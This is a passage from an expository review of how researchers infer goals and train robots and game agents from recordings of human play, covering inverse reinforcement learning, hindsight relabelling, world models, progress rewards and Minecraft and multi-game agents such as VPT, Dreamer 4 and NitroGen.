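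Games with more scoring conditions had a wider range of possible scores (0.50), partly because more conditions can add up to more totals. More shots also scored something in these games (0.22). Davidson and colleagues suggest that people often add conditions to offer bonuses and minor objectives. A longer program therefore doesn't necessarily describe a harder goal.

The method infers which game a participant was playing, given their shots and two to eight candidate games that people invented for the same scene. It scores all 36,000 shots with each candidate's program, blurs the scores slightly so that a near miss earns some credit, and converts them into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. Each attempt involves a single decision, so no planning is needed and Q is the blurred score. The method then multiplies the probabilities of the participant's recorded shots, as in the corridor,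 and chooses the game with the highest product.

The method did better than chance with every number of candidates and in every scene, though Davidson and colleagues describe it as "far from perfect". It predicts individual shots rather weakly. In games not used to tune it, the correct program gave a typical shot a probability only about 2.4 times as high as random shooting would.

One reason is that players often missed. Some may also have deliberately shown a range of outcomes, including poor ones, whereas the method assumes that players aim for a high score on every shot. The test was easier than free play in other ways. The correct game was always among the candidates, all the shots in a recording belonged to one game, and the researchers had excluded games in which the participant scored on fewer than two shots. If someone were idly launching balls, a program would first have to work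 out which shots belonged together and whether the player was keeping score.

### What people look for in a game they make up

Free play allows far more than eight goals, so it would help to know what makes a goal attractive. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 246 people rated how fun they expected various board games to be. Most of the 121 games were new variants of tic-tac-toe. People preferred games that give both players an equal chance and seldom end in a draw, that reward thinking over random moves, and that are neither very short nor very long. These three qualities, estimated by simulating novices who look one move ahead, explained 57% of the variation in the games' average ratings. Noise in the ratings limited any model to about 60%.

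*Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (Collins, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied 484 board games, each invented by a different participant who had just rated 11 example games. The examples strongly influenced what people invented. Of the participants who had seen a game with double moves, 18% invented one, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. But 4.8% of all participants invented games about making a shape, such as an L or a plus sign, although every example had been about lines.

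The researchers translated 402 of the games into programs and modelled the probability of inventing a game g as

P(g) ∝ P₀(g) exp(θU(g))

P₀(g) is a language model's estimate of how likely the game is, given the examples the participant saw, and U(g) is the fun predicted by simulated play. This is IRL applied to the choice of a goal, with θ serving as β. The best fit was θ = 5.7, which makes a game with a predicted fun of 0.6 about three times as likely as an equally familiar one with 0.4. The model fit much better with both familiarity and predicted fun than with familiarity alone.

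Participants were told to invent a game they would find fun, so some preference for fun was expected. More surprisingly, predicted fun had almost no relation to how much fun the inventors expected from their own games. When 227 other people rated a sample of the invented games, they tended to expect more fun from them than from the original 121. Predicted fun therefore seems to reflect something about what people invent on average, but it would be a poor guide to what a particular player wants.

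### From descriptions to silent recordings

People can read and correct a reward program much more easily than a neural network or a table of numbers for every place in a maze. But a program can only refer to what its language has terms for. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a reward program can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if those terms leave out something important. One person invented a board game in which players had to get four in a row and "yell Floofy", but the language for board games can't express the yelling. Davidson and colleagues say it also isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, as a program. Their language suits the bedroom games partly because they designed it around those games.

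The large number of possible programs is another difficulty. Choosing three of the 126 structures in order, with repeats allowed, gives about two million sequences before anyone chooses the objects or the points. Language models can make the search easier. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses them to write reward programs from recordings, without a description of the task, and to revise the programs until they give higher values to an expert's states than to others. With eight expert recordings per task in a simple maze game, agents trained on these rewards did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward in eight of the nine individual tasks listed. In the ninth, opening a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

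However, the maze recordings came from a program that solves the tasks optimally, and each recording stopped when it succeeded. Sapora and colleagues used only the final state of each recording as an example of the goal, but nothing in free play marks when a player has reached a goal. The team's reward programs also score one state at a time, so they would score a bounce into the bin the same as a direct throw unless the state included some history.

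Other researchers infer rewards that depend on past events from behaviour alone. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer reward machines from expert behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) work out what recordings are sufficient to do this without rewards or labels, but their demonstrations use small grid worlds.

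A program can also predict people without representing their goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use language models to write scripts that reproduce a person's actions. They find that the scripts predict people's next moves in a grid world about as well as other people do. For the player in the corridor, a script such as "walk to the end, then turn round" would predict every step without showing what the player wanted.

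Inferring a reward program from a silent recording involves the same ambiguity. Someone who repeatedly throws a ball at a wall and catches it may be counting catches, trying to keep the ball off the floor, or aiming at a mark on the wall and catching the ball only to throw it again. Davidson and colleagues made 382 recordings of people in the simulated bedroom, but used them mainly to check their programs and see which actions were possible. They learned the games' rules from what participants typed into the text boxes.

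## Robots trained on human play

A robot can learn useful skills from recordings of people playing, even if nobody works out what the players wanted. Lynch and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simulated robot arm at a desk that had a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons that controlled lights. People controlled the arm in virtual reality and played with these objects for about seven hours. In one sequence, the operator picked up the block, pushed the door aside with it, dropped it inside the cabinet and then dropped it off the table. The researchers trained a single policy on these recordings and tested it on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer or putting the block on a shelf.

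### Treating every end state as a goal

The method relies on *hindsight relabelling*. The program picks a window of a second or two from anywhere in the recording and treats the last state in it as if it had been the operator's goal, g. At each step in the window, a network receives the current state and g, and training makes the recorded action more probable by maximising

Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, g)

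This is behavioural cloning with the goal as an extra input. It produces a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes any end state a user chooses as its goal. Every window is a valid example, because the recorded actions led from its first state to its last. Seven hours at 30 steps a second contain about 756,000 steps. Windows of several lengths can start at nearly every step, which gives roughly 10 million examples.

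In the corridor with the lever and the button, the player who walked one way and then back stepped once right and once left from cell 3, so an ordinary clone would choose between the two at random there. After relabelling, the walk from cell 2 to cell 4 is an example of reaching cell 4, and the walk back is an example of reaching cell 2. The two steps no longer conflict, because the network receives a different goal with each. Relabelling doesn't reveal whether the player wanted to press the button or was only pacing, but the method doesn't require that information.

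A goal-conditioned policy doesn't need to infer what the operators wanted, because a person supplies the goal at test time. For each test, Lynch and colleagues gave the policy the final state of a demonstration of the task, so it only had to have learned how to reach that state. They also assume that operators don't spend nearly all their time on one object, an assumption they call "likely brittle". If an operator did, an IRL program would treat this as evidence of what the operator likes, while a goal-conditioned policy would just have too few examples involving the other objects.

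### Many routes to the same end state

Different operators, or the same operator on different occasions, may get from one state to another in different ways. Suppose half of the recorded movements pass to the left of a block and half to the right. A network that predicts the average movement will run into the block. A network that gives each direction a probability of 50% can still fail if it chooses left at one step and right at the next.

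The researchers' solution, Play-LMP (for "latent motor plans"), has the policy commit to one route for a while. It adds a *latent plan*, z, a list of numbers that can represent which route to take. Three networks learn together. The recognition network reads a whole window, τ, and produces a probability distribution over plans, q(z|τ). The proposal network sees only the first state and the goal, and produces its own distribution, p(z|s₁,g). The policy receives a plan drawn from the recognition network's distribution, along with the current state and the goal, and predicts the actions. Training minimises

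L = −(1/κ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g, z) + β KL(q(z|τ) ‖ p(z|s₁,g))

where κ is the number of steps in the window. The first term is small when the policy gives the recorded actions high probability, which encourages the recognition network to put useful information about the route into z. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It trains the proposal network to consider the plans that operators actually used between similar states. The weight β (unrelated to the β of Boltzmann-rationality) has to be below 1, because too much weight on the second term can lead the policy to ignore the plans altogether.

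The recognition network is not used at test time because there is no recording to give it. The proposal network generates possible plans for getting from the current state to the goal, the program picks one at random, and the policy follows it for about a second before the program picks again. Although the training data contain no task labels, windows in which the arm handles the drawer get similar plans, as do windows in which it presses buttons.

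### Coverage, and what it is worth

Play also covered a wider range of situations than task data did. Lynch and colleagues measured this with 11 numbers that describe the objects on the desk: six for the block's position and orientation, and one each for the door, the drawer and the three buttons. They divided each number's range into ten bins and counted the different combinations each dataset reached. In 90 minutes, play reached 4.2 times as many combinations as demonstrations of the 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movements. Demonstrations repeat the same tasks, so they probably contain fewer odd combinations, such as a half-open door with the block lying at an angle.

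This measure counts every combination equally, whether or not it is useful. The robot's performance is better evidence that coverage is useful. When the networks received the exact positions of the objects, Play-LMP succeeded in 85.5% of attempts at the 18 tasks. Eighteen policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. The task policies had 90 minutes of demonstrations in total and Play-LMP had up to three hours of play, but Play-LMP still reached 71.8% with only 30 minutes.

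Sharing what was learned across tasks could explain some of this result, since each task policy had about five minutes of data, while the play policy could use everything it had learned about moving the arm for every task. But the policies trained on play also coped better when the arm started away from its usual position, and they often tried again after a failure. In one test, the robot closed the sliding door on its third attempt. Lynch and colleagues suggest that operators had demonstrated recovery without meaning to, for example by accidentally dropping the block and picking it straight back up. Someone preparing a set of expert demonstrations would normally discard that recording.

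### Where relabelling misleads

Suppose an operator reaches for a button, changes their mind and opens the drawer. A window that covers all of this becomes an example of how to open the drawer, including the detour, while a window that ends earlier becomes an example of how to hold the gripper in mid-air in front of a button. The second example may be useful practice in moving the arm, but a program that treated the relabelled goals as the operator's own would wrongly infer that people want to hold the gripper there.

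Accidental end states can also teach a policy to use unreliable methods. Suppose operators trying to get a ball into a cup toss it 90 times and place it 10 times. One toss in ten goes in, and placing always works, so nine of the 19 successful examples are tosses. A policy that clones those 19 examples will toss the ball 47% of the time and succeed only 57% of the time. It doesn't learn from the 81 misses that tossing is unreliable, because relabelling turns them into examples of how to get the ball to wherever it landed.

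Some goals aren't end states. Lynch and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer slowly, which ends in the same state as opening it quickly. Similarly, bouncing a ball off a wall into a bin ends in the same state as dropping it in. Short windows contain few detours, but they also contain no project that takes longer than a couple of seconds. If a user asked for the result of a longer project, the policy would have no example of the whole project to follow.

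### Adding a few descriptions in words

End states are also awkward as instructions, because the user needs a picture of the finished job. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, added language to the same play recordings. They showed 10,000 windows, about 0.1% of the total, to people without special training and asked them "How do I go from start to finish?" One network turns their answers into lists of numbers, and another does the same for goal images. A single policy accepts either list, so it can learn to control the arm mostly from image goals and learn what the sentences mean from the small labelled set.

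One of the labels is "press the red button and then release it". The desk may look the same before and after, so the label can describe something a goal image can't. Other labels include "do nothing" and "slightly close your hand". They describe how to reproduce the clip, which may be unrelated to what the operator wanted. If one operator drops the block by accident and another on purpose, both clips could get the label "drop the object". The researchers also influenced the labels by asking for main actions, such as opening the drawer, without details of how the hand moves.

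This study offers a fairer comparison with task data, because a single policy with the same architecture learned all 18 tasks in each case. The following success rates are for policies that worked from camera images:

| Training data | One instruction | Four instructions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Task demonstrations (about 1.5 hours) | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, cut to the same length | 47.1% | 25.0% |
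| All the play (about 7 hours) | 68.6% | 52.1% |

With equal amounts of data, the policies trained on play did clearly better. Some of the advantage may come from the labels, since the play policies had 10,000 labelled windows and the task policy had 1,800 labelled demonstrations. Most of the test instructions also used wording from training. When Lynch and Sermanet used a language model trained on other text to represent the sentences, success on single instructions rose to 74.1%, and the policy handled unfamiliar synonyms better.

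### Letting the robot continue the play

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) estimate in *MimicPlay* that a task that takes 90 seconds with a remotely operated robot takes a person five seconds by hand. They recorded people playing with their own hands for ten minutes in each setting, and trained a planner to predict where a hand would go next to reach the state shown in a goal image. They trained a separate controller on robot demonstrations to follow these plans. On long kitchen tasks with 40 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% without the hand recordings. People again supplied the goals, by showing the robot a video of what to do.

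Another way to save effort is to have a robot imitate play and record the results. Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020), in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, trained a policy without goals to imitate 32 minutes of human play at the simulated desk, then let it play for ten hours. Adding these recordings to the human ones raised a goal-conditioned policy's success on the 18 tasks from 65.6% to 74.6%. Adding random movements instead made the policy worse, and adding ten hours of play from a much smaller network reduced its success to 54.2%, so the extra recordings helped only when the robot imitated play well.

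He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, took this approach further in October 2026 by using the robot's play to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. One of their tasks is to turn a cube in a robot hand with 22 joints. The process has four main stages:

1. A person plays with the cube for about 15 minutes by controlling the robot hand with a glove.
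2. A *play policy* learns to imitate these movements without any goal, then plays by itself for hours.
3. The world model learns from the robot's play to predict how the cube will move.
4. When a user asks for a particular orientation, the play policy proposes 1,024 short sequences of movements. The world model predicts the result of each, and the robot begins the one that is predicted to bring the cube closest to the goal. It carries out 25 steps and then plans again.

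The system uses the goal only in the last stage, to score predicted results. The play policy generates movements that people find natural, and the world model predicts their consequences. Neither contains information about which orientation, if any, the person operating the glove preferred.

In simulation, He and colleagues ran 128 trials that each required turning the cube more than 90 degrees. A trial counted as a success if the cube came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the goal. The play policy alone, which had no goal, succeeded by chance in 15.6% of trials. Cloning with hindsight relabelling reached 25.8% and planning reached 72.7%, both using the same 701,000 steps of robot play. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0% with that much experience, but 86.7% after 344 million steps, about 490 times as many.

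Unlike relabelled cloning, planning can combine short movements into a long turn that nobody demonstrated, and it can learn from mistakes. A toss that misses the cup still helps train a world model to predict where tosses land, whereas relabelling just assigns that toss a different goal. The researchers also trained a faster goal-conditioned policy to copy the planner's choices. It succeeded in 40.6% of trials, compared with 25.8% for relabelled play, which suggests that actions chosen to reach a goal are better examples than actions that happened to reach it. However, the policy that copied the planner also had more training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

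The second test was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Success means that the block overlaps the target by at least 90% or 95%:

| Method | 90% overlap | 95% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning play, without a goal | 64% | 28% |
| Cloning relabelled play | 74% | 36% |
| Cloning demonstrations labelled with goals | 60% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning with the same amount of data | 0% | 0% |
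| Planning with the play policy and world model | 98% | 74% |

Cloning relabelled play did at least as well as cloning demonstrations of people aiming for a stated goal. But cloning play without a goal also did surprisingly well, perhaps because the block can pass over the target by chance, so this test is a weak measure of what goal labels add. Planning brought by far the largest improvement. None of the alternatives planned with a world model trained on task data, so the results show how much a robot can do with play, but not that task data would have been worse for training the world model.

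Ordinary measures of imitation can miss important differences in the quality of play policies. He and colleagues compared two policies with similar errors in predicting the person's movements. One predicted a single movement at a time, and the other could represent several alternatives. The second turned the cube more than twice as fast and covered 84% of the possible transitions between orientations, compared with 55% for the first. The first had probably averaged over different ways of moving, the same problem that latent plans address.

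On a real robot hand, planning succeeded in 68.6% of trials at the 0.4-radian threshold, while the play policy alone succeeded in 20.9%. He and colleagues describe the hardware results as provisional.

### Which recordings make the best world model

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, March 2026) directly compares world models trained on different kinds of data. The models predict video of a robot arm handling objects such as a bowl, blocks and a towel. One model learned from human demonstrations, another from people freely operating the arm, and a third from what the researchers call autonomous robot play, with six hours of data for each.

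For the robot's play, a model that processes images and text proposes an instruction for the scene, such as "push the object forward", and an existing robot policy tries to carry it out. The system varies the wording because unfamiliar wording makes the robot behave in more varied ways. Every recorded attempt has an instruction, so the recordings are closer to task data than the word "play" suggests, but the robot often fails and its failures stay in the data.

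Failures were useful training data. Yin and colleagues compared predicted and real video for more than 500 clips, using a measure of visual difference on which lower is better. For successful actions, the models trained on demonstrations, human play and robot play scored almost the same, at 0.084, 0.086 and 0.082 respectively. For missed grasps, they scored 0.080, 0.071 and 0.066. Human play also gave slightly better predictions than demonstrations for slides, slips, collisions and changes of shape. The models trained on human data often predicted success when the robot had failed, which is understandable for the model trained on demonstrations, since they contain few failures.

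The advantage of human play disappeared in a more practical test. Yin and colleagues had 18 robot policies act inside each world model and compared the predicted success rates with the real ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the model trained on robot play, while the model trained on human play did worst and often produced blurry images. They suggest that human play was varied in ways that didn't match how robot policies behave. So the value of coverage depends on whether it includes the situations that will matter later, and we can't tell that from a count like the one for the simulated desk.

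The researchers also increased the robot's play data to 30 hours, and the world model's predictions kept improving, whereas adding more human data helped only slightly. When they used this play-trained model to improve two policies by trial and error, real-world success rose by up to 65%. But trial and error requires a reward, which they trained on a small set of task demonstrations rather than on play.

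### Why progress rewards need task data

Yin and colleagues' reward measured progress, an increasingly common choice in robotics. A progress model estimates from video how much of a task a robot has completed. Unlike an IRL program, it doesn't have to infer the goal from someone's behaviour, because its training data already include the goal.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict progress through a task from the instruction and the video so far. If a successful demonstration lasts T steps, its progress at step t is t/T, so four seconds into a ten-second recording of someone opening a drawer, progress is 0.4. When the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the label is 0 throughout.

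Successful demonstrations don't show what failure looks like, so Zhang and colleagues make artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. If a robot grasps a cup at step 60 of 100 and the video then runs back to step 40, the robot appears to let go of the cup, and the progress label falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Without the reversed clips, the model was much worse at ranking failures, near-successes and successes correctly. With the full method, an hour of practice on a pair of real robot arms raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene and tell the program when the robot had succeeded.

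The label t/T requires an instruction, a start, an end and a successful result, and unsegmented play has none of these. If the eight-step walk along the corridor and back were treated as one successful attempt, progress in cell 3 would be 0.25 on the way out and 0.75 on the way back. Pressing the button would count as half of the task, and returning to the lever would complete it, whatever the player had wanted. Hindsight relabelling could give each window an end, but the label would then measure progress towards wherever the window happened to stop. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* also points out that the same observation can represent different amounts of progress under different tasks, so nobody can assign the label without choosing a task first.

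Time is an imperfect measure of progress even in task data. If someone drops a bottle and picks it up again, t/T keeps rising while the bottle is on the floor. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore marked the stages and mistakes in 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Their label rises through each stage and falls during a mistake, and the model trained on it estimated progress more accurately than an earlier model. The stages for a bottle are grasp, scan, place and reset. Nobody could write such a list for a Minecraft player who might be building a hut or just stacking dirt.

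In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid giving failed attempts a progress label, because progress in them can go up and down and takes a lot of work to mark. Their model also learns from comparisons. Given an instruction and two recordings, it predicts which recording carries out the instruction better. A successful demonstration should rank above a failed attempt, and a recording of the right task above one of another task. On robots and scenes new to the model, the agreement between its ranking and the correct one (where 1 is perfect) was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons, and 0.64 when the comparisons included failed attempts. Even with successful demonstrations, Liang and colleagues had to check samples from each source to find where the task ended, because some operators had left the recording running.

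The researchers also applied the finished model to unlabelled play by a two-armed robot. Given an instruction such as stirring a pot, the model found the 100 most relevant segments, and the researchers trained a policy on them. On two tasks, these policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on segments found by the best alternative method. The play contained good examples of stirring, but the model could find them only after a person had asked for stirring. Someone could run the same search with thousands of instructions and label each segment with the one that fits best. Like the labels that Lynch and Sermanet collected, these would not show why the operator acted. An operator who stirs an empty pot may be practising, pretending to cook or enjoying the noise.

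## Agents trained on recorded video-game play: from Minecraft to a thousand games

The robots trained on play learned from recordings that included the operator's commands, which most recorded video-game play lacks. People have uploaded a huge amount of video of their own games, but it shows only the screen, and behavioural cloning also requires the player's key presses. In 2022, Baker and colleagues inferred the missing key presses for about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video and trained an agent on the result. Later agents have outperformed theirs, but several still use recordings or methods from that work.

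### Working out which keys the player pressed

Baker and colleagues used an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers an action from what the screen showed before and after it. A clone has to predict the action from the earlier images alone:

Inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

Clone: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the image at step t, and T is the last step of the clip. If the view swings left between two images, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left. Predicting that movement in advance is much harder, because it depends on where the player wants to go. An inverse dynamics model has to learn how the game responds to the controls, but not what players want.

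This lets the model learn from about a hundredth of the data that a behavioral clone needs. Baker and colleagues trained it on 1,962 hours of recordings by paid players, including their key presses and mouse movements. On recordings it hadn't seen, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, might have been enough.

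A web search for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found about 270,000 hours of video. The researchers kept only footage of survival mode, in which players start with nothing and have to gather or make everything, and removed segments with overlays such as channel logos or the player's face. The remaining 70,000 hours are not a fair sample of what people do in Minecraft because they exclude creative mode, where players can build whatever they like without collecting materials first. Many of the players were also making tutorials or entertaining an audience, which may have influenced the goals they chose.

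### An agent without a goal

Baker and colleagues trained a network with half a billion parameters to imitate the play in the labelled video, then let it play for an hour at a time. Without instructions, it cut down trees, turned the logs into planks, hunted animals, ate berries, fought zombies at night and took items from village chests. It also climbed by jumping and placing a block underneath itself. Random key presses would almost never collect even one log, which takes 60 attacks in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would manage that about once in a billion billion attempts.

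But the clone made much less than people do. The paid players made an average of 5.44 crafting tables an hour, which they needed for most tools, and the clone made 0.19. Some of this gap is probably a lack of skill. A clone also has trouble sticking to a goal, because at each step it reproduces an average over the goals that players might have:

π(a | o) = Σ_g P(g | o) π(a | o, g)

P(g | o) is the proportion of players with goal g among those whose recent images were o. If 60% of the players at a spot are collecting wood and 40% are heading for a cave, the clone will set off towards the trees about 60% of the time, and a little later it will face the same choice again. Its recent actions give some indication of what it was doing, but *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that it sees only the last 128 images, or 6.4 seconds. Anything it began earlier can affect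 its behaviour only through what is still on the screen, such as the items it is carrying. The same work describes a policy cloned from Minecraft video as "generic and undirected", like the game itself.

### Narrower recordings and a hand-written reward

To make the clone more purposeful, Baker and colleagues continued training it on recordings of people with similar goals, using two datasets. The first was about 3,000 hours of web video in which players seemed to be starting a new world. After training on it, the agent crafted 5.5 times as much as before but did nothing new. The second was about 420 hours of play by people paid and asked to build a basic house in ten minutes. When trained on this dataset instead, the agent crafted 59 times as much as before and began to make wooden and stone tools.

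So the task data had a much larger effect than seven times as much web video. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the house recordings contained real key presses and the web video had only inferred ones. Many of the house builders also began by making tools, which is what the researchers measured. Even so, the result suggests that the original clone was capable of more than its performance showed. Its performance stopped improving a third of the way through training, but versions saved later continued to do better after further training on the house recordings.

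The agent did not find diamonds through imitation alone, so Baker and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning. They wrote a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with higher values for later items and lower values for those that players need in bulk. The agent then played about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or more than 20 years of continuous play. When this training started from the clone trained on new-world videos, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

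An agent that started from random behaviour never learned to collect logs reliably, because it almost never stumbled on a reward. The clone already did many of the things that people do, so trial and error could reveal which of them led to rewards. During this training, the researchers also penalised the agent for straying too far from the clone's behaviour. Without the penalty, it forgot skills such as making a wooden pickaxe before they became useful. Recorded play therefore supplied most of the skills, but the researchers alone chose diamonds as the goal. Players in the videos also built farms and explored villages, and the recordings contain nothing that ranks one of these activities above another.

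A user can't choose a goal for the original clone either. Baker and colleagues tried giving it the words players spoke in the videos as an extra input, but this made it only weakly steerable.

### Adding a goal to the clone

Lifshitz and colleagues introduced STEVE-1 in 2023. It adds a goal to the VPT clone through hindsight relabelling, the method Lynch and colleagues used with robots. During training, the goal is a summary of what the recording shows a little later. A network that had already learned to match Minecraft video with text produces this summary, and another network translates a user's sentence into the kind of summary a matching clip would have. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AceAction-5M* that users can also get STEVE-1 to do longer jobs by giving it a series of smaller goals.

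GROOT, by Cai and colleagues (2024), takes an example video as its goal. One network compresses a clip into a list of numbers, and a policy learns to reproduce the player's actions with that list as an extra input. This resembles Play-LMP, except that the user supplies a recording at test time. The video can show how to do something as well as the result, so a user could specify bouncing a ball into a bin rather than dropping it in. But the video doesn't show which details matter. For example, a clip of someone stacking dirt beside a river doesn't show whether the river is part of the request.

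### Practising inside a predicted Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which instead uses recorded play to train a world model. The model learns to predict the next images of Minecraft from earlier images and the player's actions. An agent can then practise in the predicted game without playing the real one.

The data were 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings from VPT, with a log of in-game events. Hafner and colleagues used these events to define 20 tasks, with a reward whenever the matching event occurred. A network learned to predict this reward from the images and the name of the task. The agent then cloned stretches of play in which someone had completed a task, and finally practised in the world model to earn more of the predicted reward. In the test, the agent was given a fixed sequence of tasks leading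 towards diamonds.

These labels record what happened but not what the player intended. If a player broke a tree only to clear a path, the log they picked up would still count as a success at collecting wood. This does no harm when the researchers want an agent that collects wood, but it means the reward model contains no information about how much the players valued wood.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of 1,000 hour-long games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. The best VPT agent trained only by imitation used about 100 times as much data, but it made sticks in 53% of games and did not reliably get further. VPT's agent with reinforcement learning found diamonds far more often, but unlike Dreamer 4, it had practised in the real game. Learning without that practice makes Dreamer 4's method more suitable for robots, since trial and error with a real robot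 can be slow or dangerous.

Practice in the world model also made the agent faster than the clones, partly because Dreamer 4 discounts future rewards by 0.3% per step. At 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. This discount strongly favors speed, an incentive that human players who stop to look at the view evidently don't have.

The world model needed very little information about the players' actions. Key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours gave it 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of accuracy and 100% on another. Hafner and colleagues trained its predictions on ordinary play, without the extra successful examples that the agent cloned, because those could make the model too optimistic. Yin and colleagues found this problem when they trained a robot world model on demonstrations.

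A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside this world model, such as digging a pit or building a wall, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier model. When a player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that the player had never built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis modeling the game's rules poorly. Players who place a few blocks often go on to build something large, so Oasis may also have learned to predict large structures without learning that they depend on the player's actions.

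### Reading the controller on the screen

Inverse dynamics models need recordings with known key presses from each game, and these take a lot of work to collect for hundreds of games. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, avoided this by using videos that already show the player's actions. Some players display a small gamepad in the corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed.

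The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos. Their software compares 25 images from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers to find the gamepad. A network then reads the buttons and the position of each joystick from pairs of consecutive images. To train it, the researchers pasted artificial gamepads with known settings onto game images, which gave them eight million examples without labelling by hand. On recordings with known inputs, the network read the buttons correctly 96% of the time, and its estimates accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick positions. Before training the agent, the researchers covered the gamepad so that the agent couldn't copy the inputs from the screen.

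They also discarded stretches in which the player did nothing for more than half the time, because otherwise the agent learned to do nothing too often. That left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The filter is sensible for training a capable player, but it would also remove footage of someone who had stopped to think or to watch something in the game. Players originally used the on-screen gamepads mostly in speedrunning, where they try to finish a game as fast as possible. Over half the hours come from action role-playing games and platform games, which usually supply a goal, such as defeating a boss or reaching the end of a level. The recordings are therefore less open-ended than Minecraft play, although nobody assigned the players a task.

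This probably helps explain why NitroGen works with so little information. It takes a single image, with no instructions, and produces the next 16 actions. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it earlier images as well. They tested it on tasks where the opening image makes clear what to do. An image of a boss about to attack may be enough to show that, but an image of a Minecraft player in front of four blocks of dirt is not.

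Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, stress that playing one game well and transferring to another are separate achievements. NitroGen's most quoted result, an improvement of "up to 52%", is about transfer. Magne and colleagues left one game out of NitroGen's training data, then trained two agents on a limited amount of play from that game. One started from NitroGen and the other from scratch, with the same design, data and computing power. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action role-playing game, the agent that started from NitroGen had a 52% higher success rate on combat tasks, in relative terms. A rise from 25% to 38%, for example, would be a 52% improvement.

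In the same game, the relative improvement was 25% on navigation but only 5% on tasks specific to that game. The average improvement was 10% in a second game, which is seen from above and is less like most of the training data. NitroGen had apparently learned skills that many games share, such as dodging and finding a way forward, but these helped little where a game has its own rules.

### More data, larger models and repeated key presses

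In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released Open-P2P, over 8,300 hours of play in many 3D games, recorded with the players' key presses and mouse movements. They trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 6% to 100% of this data. The error in predicting players' key presses followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same percentage.

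The gains in actual play were smaller. In a simple hovercraft race, the smallest network averaged 41.1 seconds per lap and the largest averaged 36.8. In a shooting game, the smallest scored 25.3 and the largest 26.6, a difference well within the variation between attempts. Some of Yue and colleagues' early networks predicted recorded play well but played badly. They traced much of this to differences, some invisible to the eye, between the compressed video used in training and the uncompressed images in the live game.

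Larger networks and more data also helped with *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. A driving program might learn to brake when its own brake lights are on, because the two always go together in recordings. In games, this usually means repeating the previous action. A player holding down the forward key is nearly always still holding it a twentieth of a second later, so a network can predict the player's actions well without using the screen image.

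*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that over 90% of the actions in its recordings were repeats. Baker and colleagues had removed steps in which players did nothing, but sometimes waiting is the right thing to do. The Game-TARS researchers instead gave each repeat less weight in training, so that the first step of a new action counts in full, the second for half, the third for a quarter, and so on. If a player walks forward for three seconds, those 60 steps count for about as much as two steps of new actions. Training therefore puts more weight on the moments when players change what they are doing. Players also change goals at some of those moments, although most are probably just turns and jumps.

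The rest of the method relies on scale. The researchers started with a model that already understood images and text, and continued its training on more than 500 billion tokens (the small units into which such models divide their data). The data included over 20,000 hours of gameplay, as well as recordings of people using ordinary software. The model acts the same way in every program, by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys. With less than 10 billion tokens of training, these general actions worked no better in Minecraft than a more specialised set. With the full training, Game-TARS succeeded about twice as often on Minecraft tasks as the best earlier agent.

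### Labels that a model writes afterwards

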